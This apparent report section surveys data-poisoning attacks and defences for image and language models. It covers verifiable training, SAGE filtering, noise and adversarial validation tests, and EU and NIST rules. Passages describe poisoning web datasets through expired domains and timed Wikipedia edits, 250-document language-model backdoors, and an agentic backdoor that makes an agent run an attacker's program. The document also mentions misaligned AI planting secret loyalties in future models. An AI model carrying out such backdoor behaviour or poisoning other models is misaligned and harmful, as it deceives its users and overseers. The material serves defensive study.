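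Averaging doesn't help if the trainer has corrupted the model's answers throughout the region around a chosen input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) therefore query the model at random points that need not be near that input. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to detect them.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers modulo some fixed number but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user draws a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

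Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function. To find the output for an input $x^*$, the client picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, queries the model at both and uses the straight line through the two outputs to estimate the output at $x^*$. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each point on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere in the input space, so a model that is accurate on average will usually answer correctly there, even if the trainer corrupted everything near $x^*$.

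The method needs no new labelled data, but extending the line can magnify errors. To keep the error to at most 0.1 with 100 input values, the basic guarantee requires the original model to be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. The researchers also give methods for polynomials and for functions dominated by a few simple patterns, such as shallow decision trees. All of these methods assume that the correct labels have a known structure, which nobody has shown for ordinary photographs. Where the assumption holds, the defence should also work for a model that poisoned data made fragile, because the model only needs good average accuracy.

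### Proving how a model was trained

The client could instead demand proof that the company trained the model as agreed. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the private data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such proofs are much harder for training than for a single answer, because training takes many steps, often involves randomness and carries information from each step to the next.

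Proofs of training still take too long to be practical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a VGG-11 network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a natural place to start, because some methods change only a small added component. But a proof of fine-tuning alone gives no assurance about the underlying model.

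*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a short fingerprint of the weights at each training step and has a checker replay a random sample of steps, which avoids having to prove every calculation. For a language model with about 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Sampling is better at catching extensive cheating than a few false steps. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a single false step is missed 99% of the time, but the chance of missing all of 500 false steps is less than 1%. The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a protected program that signs the records.

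Liu and Sharma's checker has the starting weights and can confirm that training began from them, but this does not show that the trainer drew them honestly. The random-feature backdoor is already present in the random numbers before training begins. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if training also changed the random layer.

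In Liang and colleagues' method, the trainer proves how well a finished language model performs, rather than how it was trained. The trainer first commits to the weights, which prevents later changes. The auditor then chooses the test data, so the trainer can't tailor the model to the test, and the trainer proves the model's score on that data. Producing the proof for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds. The auditor learns only how the model behaves on the chosen inputs, so a signature backdoor would still pass.

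A proof of training also can't show that the data were clean. An honest company could train on pictures altered by deferred poisoning, prove that it followed every step correctly, and still deliver a fragile model. The client therefore also needs to know where the data came from.

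## What a training pipeline has to check

Deferred poisoning clearly harmed CIFAR-10 networks only when the attacker altered about 40% of the training images, or 20,000 pictures. Few people could do that. A backdoor in a language model may need only a few hundred web pages, which almost anyone could publish. The useful checks at each stage of a pipeline therefore depend on who has access to the data there and how much of it they can change.

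### How much data each attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

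The table compares this dose with those of four attacks on CIFAR-10 models. All are doses that worked, and smaller ones might too.

| What the attacker achieved | Altered examples | Share of the training data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gibberish after a trigger, in a language model with 13 billion weights | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens |
| A smaller certified radius for one chosen picture | 500 pictures | 1% |
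| A wrong answer for one chosen picture, despite mild adversarial training | 2,000 pictures | 4% |
| Smaller certified radii for a whole class | 5,000 pictures | 10% |
| General fragility after ordinary training | 20,000 pictures | 40% |

Broader harm requires a larger share of altered pictures, probably because clean data never contradict a backdoor, whose trigger does not appear in them. A poison that makes a model fragile on ordinary pictures would have to counteract every clean picture, because clean pictures still contain the features that make a model robust. If that is right, an attacker would need more altered pictures in a larger dataset. He and colleagues varied the share within one dataset of fixed size, so their results can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of altered pictures.

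### Collection

Outsiders can poison a dataset while someone is collecting it from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this, one of which uses expired domains. Many large picture datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the pictures, depending on which of ten datasets they chose.

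The other way uses Wikipedia. Editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but the official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore change an article just before it is copied, and the change stays in the snapshot even after an editor reverts it on the site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset for language models.

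Shares of this size are enough for some backdoors and targeted attacks. They are probably too small for deferred poisoning, which clearly worked at about 50 times the largest share that $1,000 would buy. More money would help only up to a point, because the attacker can buy only lapsed domains. But if the number of pictures mattered rather than the share, the $60 purchase would already provide twice the 20,000 used on CIFAR-10.

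A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if a single bit does, protects against lapsed domains. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check after Carlini and colleagues told their maintainers about the problem. The check also discards pictures that have changed harmlessly, for instance because a website resized them or saved them in another format. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommend taking snapshots in a random order, or waiting before including an edit so that moderators have time to undo it.

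A matching hash proves only that the picture has not changed since the maintainer added it to the list, so a picture that was already poisoned at that point will still match.

### Storage and preprocessing

Altering 40% of a dataset is much easier for someone who handles all of it. The company that hosts the dataset, the developer of a popular download program, or an employee who can write to the storage system could do it. An attacker could also use the team's own preprocessing code, which resizes and converts every picture. A supplier who provides half of the pictures could alter enough of them without touching anyone else's.

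Published hashes don't reveal tampering if the host altered the pictures before computing the hashes. A team can compare the dataset with an older copy from an independent source, or trace a sample of pictures back to the people who took them. To check preprocessing, the team can keep the raw files, run the same code on a separate machine and compare hashes of the results. A change of 3/255 per pixel value is hard to see but always changes the hash. This comparison works only if the code gives the same output each time, so any random step has to use recorded random numbers. The comparison can't reveal malicious code that both machines run.

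Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, has the longest list of possible attackers: employees, foreign states and misaligned AI systems that might train a future model to be secretly loyal to someone. The note recommends that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data, including data that models generate partway through training. A team could then filter the data before training or search the records after a suspicious result. The author suspects, without a survey to support it, that leading companies currently audit their finished models but do not keep such records.

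### Filtering out poisoned pictures

People are bad at spotting clean-label poisons, which change the picture but leave the label correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of them. Many automatic filters need a set of clean examples for comparison, and some stop working when less than 1% of that set is poisoned. A single poisoned picture among 100 made one detector perform worse than chance.

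SAGE needs far fewer verified examples, but some of them have to be poisons. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the defender has two clean pictures from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on another dataset, CIFAR-100, turns each picture into a list of features. SAGE then compares every remaining training picture $i$ with the 22 verified ones:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

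Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of pictures $i$ and $j$, with a maximum of 1, and $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean picture. The constant τ sets how much more weight the most similar pictures get. SAGE discards picture $i$ if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. With τ = 13, the two poisons outweigh the 20 clean pictures when picture $i$'s similarity to the poisons is about 0.18 higher than its similarity to the clean pictures.

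Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three targeted attacks with 500 poisoned pictures each. SAGE found at least 480 of the poisons on average and discarded 1.5% to 2.0% of the training data, of which 35% to 51% was clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the poisons, but removing them still reduced one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It was less effective against backdoors, which still worked on 13% to 46% of pictures with the trigger.

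Deferred poisoning was not among the attacks tested, and it would probably be harder to filter. The poisons in each targeted or backdoor attack have something in common because they serve one goal. Deferred poisoning computes a separate change for each picture in every class, so the two poisons the defender must already have found might not resemble the rest. If the attacker altered every picture, the training data would contain no clean examples to verify, and a perfect filter would discard the whole dataset.

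An attacker who knows about SAGE could make the poisons less alike, though they would probably be less effective. Han and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. They also did not test what happens when someone mistakenly verifies a poisoned picture as clean.

### Training

Training can be poisoned even when the stored files are clean. In one version of Granziol's backdoor attack, the training code adds the trigger as it loads a picture, so the stored dataset never changes. To catch this, an auditor has to inspect the batches that reach the network, or replay some of the training steps from records as Liu and Sharma propose. The auditor also needs to know where the random numbers came from, because a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in them.

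A team that trains adversarially should measure accuracy under attack on both the training pictures and clean validation pictures. ADVIN produced a clear gap between the two. Hypocritical poison is harder to notice because clean accuracy rises, so the team also needs to know what accuracy under attack to expect.

### A noise test with 400 pictures

Validation is the best opportunity to catch deferred poisoning, provided that the validation pictures come from a source the attacker could not reach. With Gaussian noise added to the pictures, He and colleagues' clean VGG16 network had 80% accuracy and the poisoned one 45%. Suppose an engineer tests each network on 400 noisy pictures. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary with the choice of pictures, is

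$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{400}+\frac{0.45\times0.55}{400}}\approx0.032$$

The difference of 0.35 is about 11 standard errors, so chance in picking the pictures can't explain it. The closest pair in that experiment, the ResNet50 networks under Poisson noise, had accuracies of 61% and 50%, which still differ by about 3 standard errors.

The poisoned networks were trained on fully poisoned data, and validation without noise would already have raised suspicion. On clean pictures, the clean VGG16 network had 89% accuracy and the poisoned one had 75%, a difference of about 5 standard errors with 400 pictures each. The noise test also shows that the poisoned network is more fragile, because it lost far more accuracy to noise than the clean one did.

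A noise test would be most valuable when only 40% of the data is poisoned, because clean accuracy then falls by 2 points, which is less than one standard error with 400 pictures. He et al. did not test these networks with noise. If the noisy accuracies were 80% and 77%, an engineer would need about 3,400 pictures per network for the 3-point difference to equal 3 standard errors.

Two networks trained on the same clean data with different starting weights can perform differently under noise, and using more pictures doesn't remove this variation. The published figures don't show how large it is, so an engineer would need to compare several clean networks to measure the normal range.

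### Where a trusted reference comes from

The calculation assumes that the engineer has a suitable clean network for comparison. In He and colleagues' experiments, the clean ResNet18 had 60% accuracy with Gaussian noise, 20 points lower than the clean VGG16. An engineer who used the VGG16 as the reference would wrongly reject the clean ResNet18, because the difference is about 6 standard errors. The reference therefore needs the same architecture and training method as the network under test.

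An engineer can train a reference network on a small set of pictures of known origin, such as new photographs that the team took and labelled itself. A network trained on 5,000 pictures will usually be less accurate than one trained on 50,000, so the engineer can compare the reference with a second network trained in the same way on 5,000 pictures drawn at random from the suspect collection. The random sample should contain about the same share of poison as the whole collection. The new photographs also have to resemble the old ones, since a different camera could change the result by itself.

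The verified set can also be useful after training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that many post-training defences use a small clean set to detect a poisoned model or restore normal behaviour.

The team already has its earlier releases, and one of them is a good reference if its training data predate the attack and its architecture is the same. If both versions trained on the same poisoned collection, they will be equally fragile and comparing them will not expose the problem. Teams can make future comparisons easier by saving a fixed set of clean and noisy pictures, along with the results of every release.

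Without a reference, a team can still set a minimum. For example, it could measure the noise its cameras produce in poor light and require 75% accuracy at that level. The clean ResNet18 might also fail this test, but a network that is too inaccurate in its working conditions is unsuitable whether or not anyone poisoned it.

### Adversarial tests and other kinds of damage

Adversarial tests distinguish the published clean and poisoned networks even more clearly than noise does. With a test budget of 1/255, the clean VGG16 kept 65% accuracy under FGSM and the poisoned one kept 14%. With 400 pictures each, that gap is about 17 standard errors. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, He and colleagues got nearly the same result, 66% and 14%.

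The perturbation budget has to be small, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail at the standard 8/255 with or without poison. An engineer should try several small budgets and use strong attacks such as AutoAttack. At least one attack should be gradient-free, to rule out gradient masking.

Corruption benchmarks measure how models handle accidental damage to images. CIFAR-10-C, for example, applies 15 main kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths. For testing the claim that deferred poisoning makes road-sign models fail in fog, it would be better than random noise.

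All of these tests are weaker if the attacker knows about them. An attacker who knows which noise the team uses could look for a poison that leaves the model tolerant of that noise but weak against adversarial changes. Public benchmarks have the same problem because the attacker can download them. The team can keep the type and strength of its noise secret. Forethought suggests restricting knowledge of filters and audits within a company, though secrecy does not help against an insider who runs the tests.

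Even a perfect robustness test would miss a targeted attack on one picture or a backdoor whose trigger is not in the test. To prevent these attacks, the team has to rely on controlling the data and the training process.

### Release

The model that passed the tests has to be the one that users receive. Forethought warns that an attacker might find it easier to replace a deployed model than to poison its training data, and suspects that leading AI companies do not reliably prevent this. A team can record a hash of the tested weights and have the servers check it before loading the model. Converting the weights to a lower-precision format changes the hash and may change the model's robustness, so the team should test the converted version.

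Hypocritical examples could also make a bad model pass a final acceptance test. If the customer records hashes of the test pictures before training starts, they can detect any later change to the files. Hashes don't protect against altered signs on a real road, so a test there needs fresh pictures from places the attacker could not predict.

Some fragility will appear only once the model is in use. A team that saves a sample of real inputs and has people label them can compare accuracy in good and bad conditions. If accuracy falls in rain or poor light, the team has a reason to run the noise and adversarial tests again, though the fall doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data.

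### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance and requires no particular test. It gives organisations a common vocabulary for attacks and lists ways to reduce the risk, including access controls, data cleaning and records of where data came from. It has no separate category for poisons that lower robustness, so a team working through its list of poisoning attacks might check for lower accuracy, targeted errors and backdoors but never measure fragility.

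Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems the law classifies as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, and the article separately names adversarial examples. Together these duties cover the harm from deferred poisoning, since a provider who checked only clean accuracy would have no evidence of robustness. The article sets no test budget or minimum score, so much depends on the technical standards providers use to show compliance.

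The EU has postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, by The National Law Review (2026), gives both new dates. The road-sign example from the deferred poisoning paper would mostly fall outside Article 15, because the Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law.

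### Does poisoned data make language models fragile?

Published research on language models covers triggers and shifted opinions more than general fragility. The most complete attack is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run an attacker's program.

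One trigger was a file path containing the name of a company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker does not have to insert anything after release. With this trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model.

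Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. They never produced the malicious command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks. As in deferred poisoning, normal validation looks fine, but here the harm requires a trigger.

Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking phrases almost never set off their backdoors in the language-switching and fine-tuning experiments, so these models had learned a precise response and had not become sensitive to small changes in general. The team did not test whether the 250-document backdoor survives realistic training after the first stage. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

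Poison can also change answers without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison placed in public discussions to make models favour one of two named entities. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million weights favoured the target entity 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. After the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the backdoor was strongest in the largest model. The two kinds of poison train models to do very different things, so neither result gives a general rule about model size.

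*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that models' sensitivity to gibberish and language-switching poison changes during training, so a result from one checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

Studies of language models often compare performance before and after poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) collects both measurements for each attack, along with the share of data poisoned and the attack's success rate. Comparing performance on ordinary prompts would miss a poison that only made a model less robust, just as measuring clean accuracy misses one in image models.

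Testing for such a poison is harder with text, because a language model reads whole tokens and text has no direct equivalent of changing each pixel by 1/255. A researcher could introduce spelling mistakes, reorder a list or rephrase a question without changing its meaning, then count how often the answer becomes wrong. Comparing that rate between poisoned and clean models of the same size would show whether the poison had made the poisoned models fragile. Hu and colleagues have already trained suitable pairs of models, so a first test of whether backdoors have this side effect would not require training new ones.
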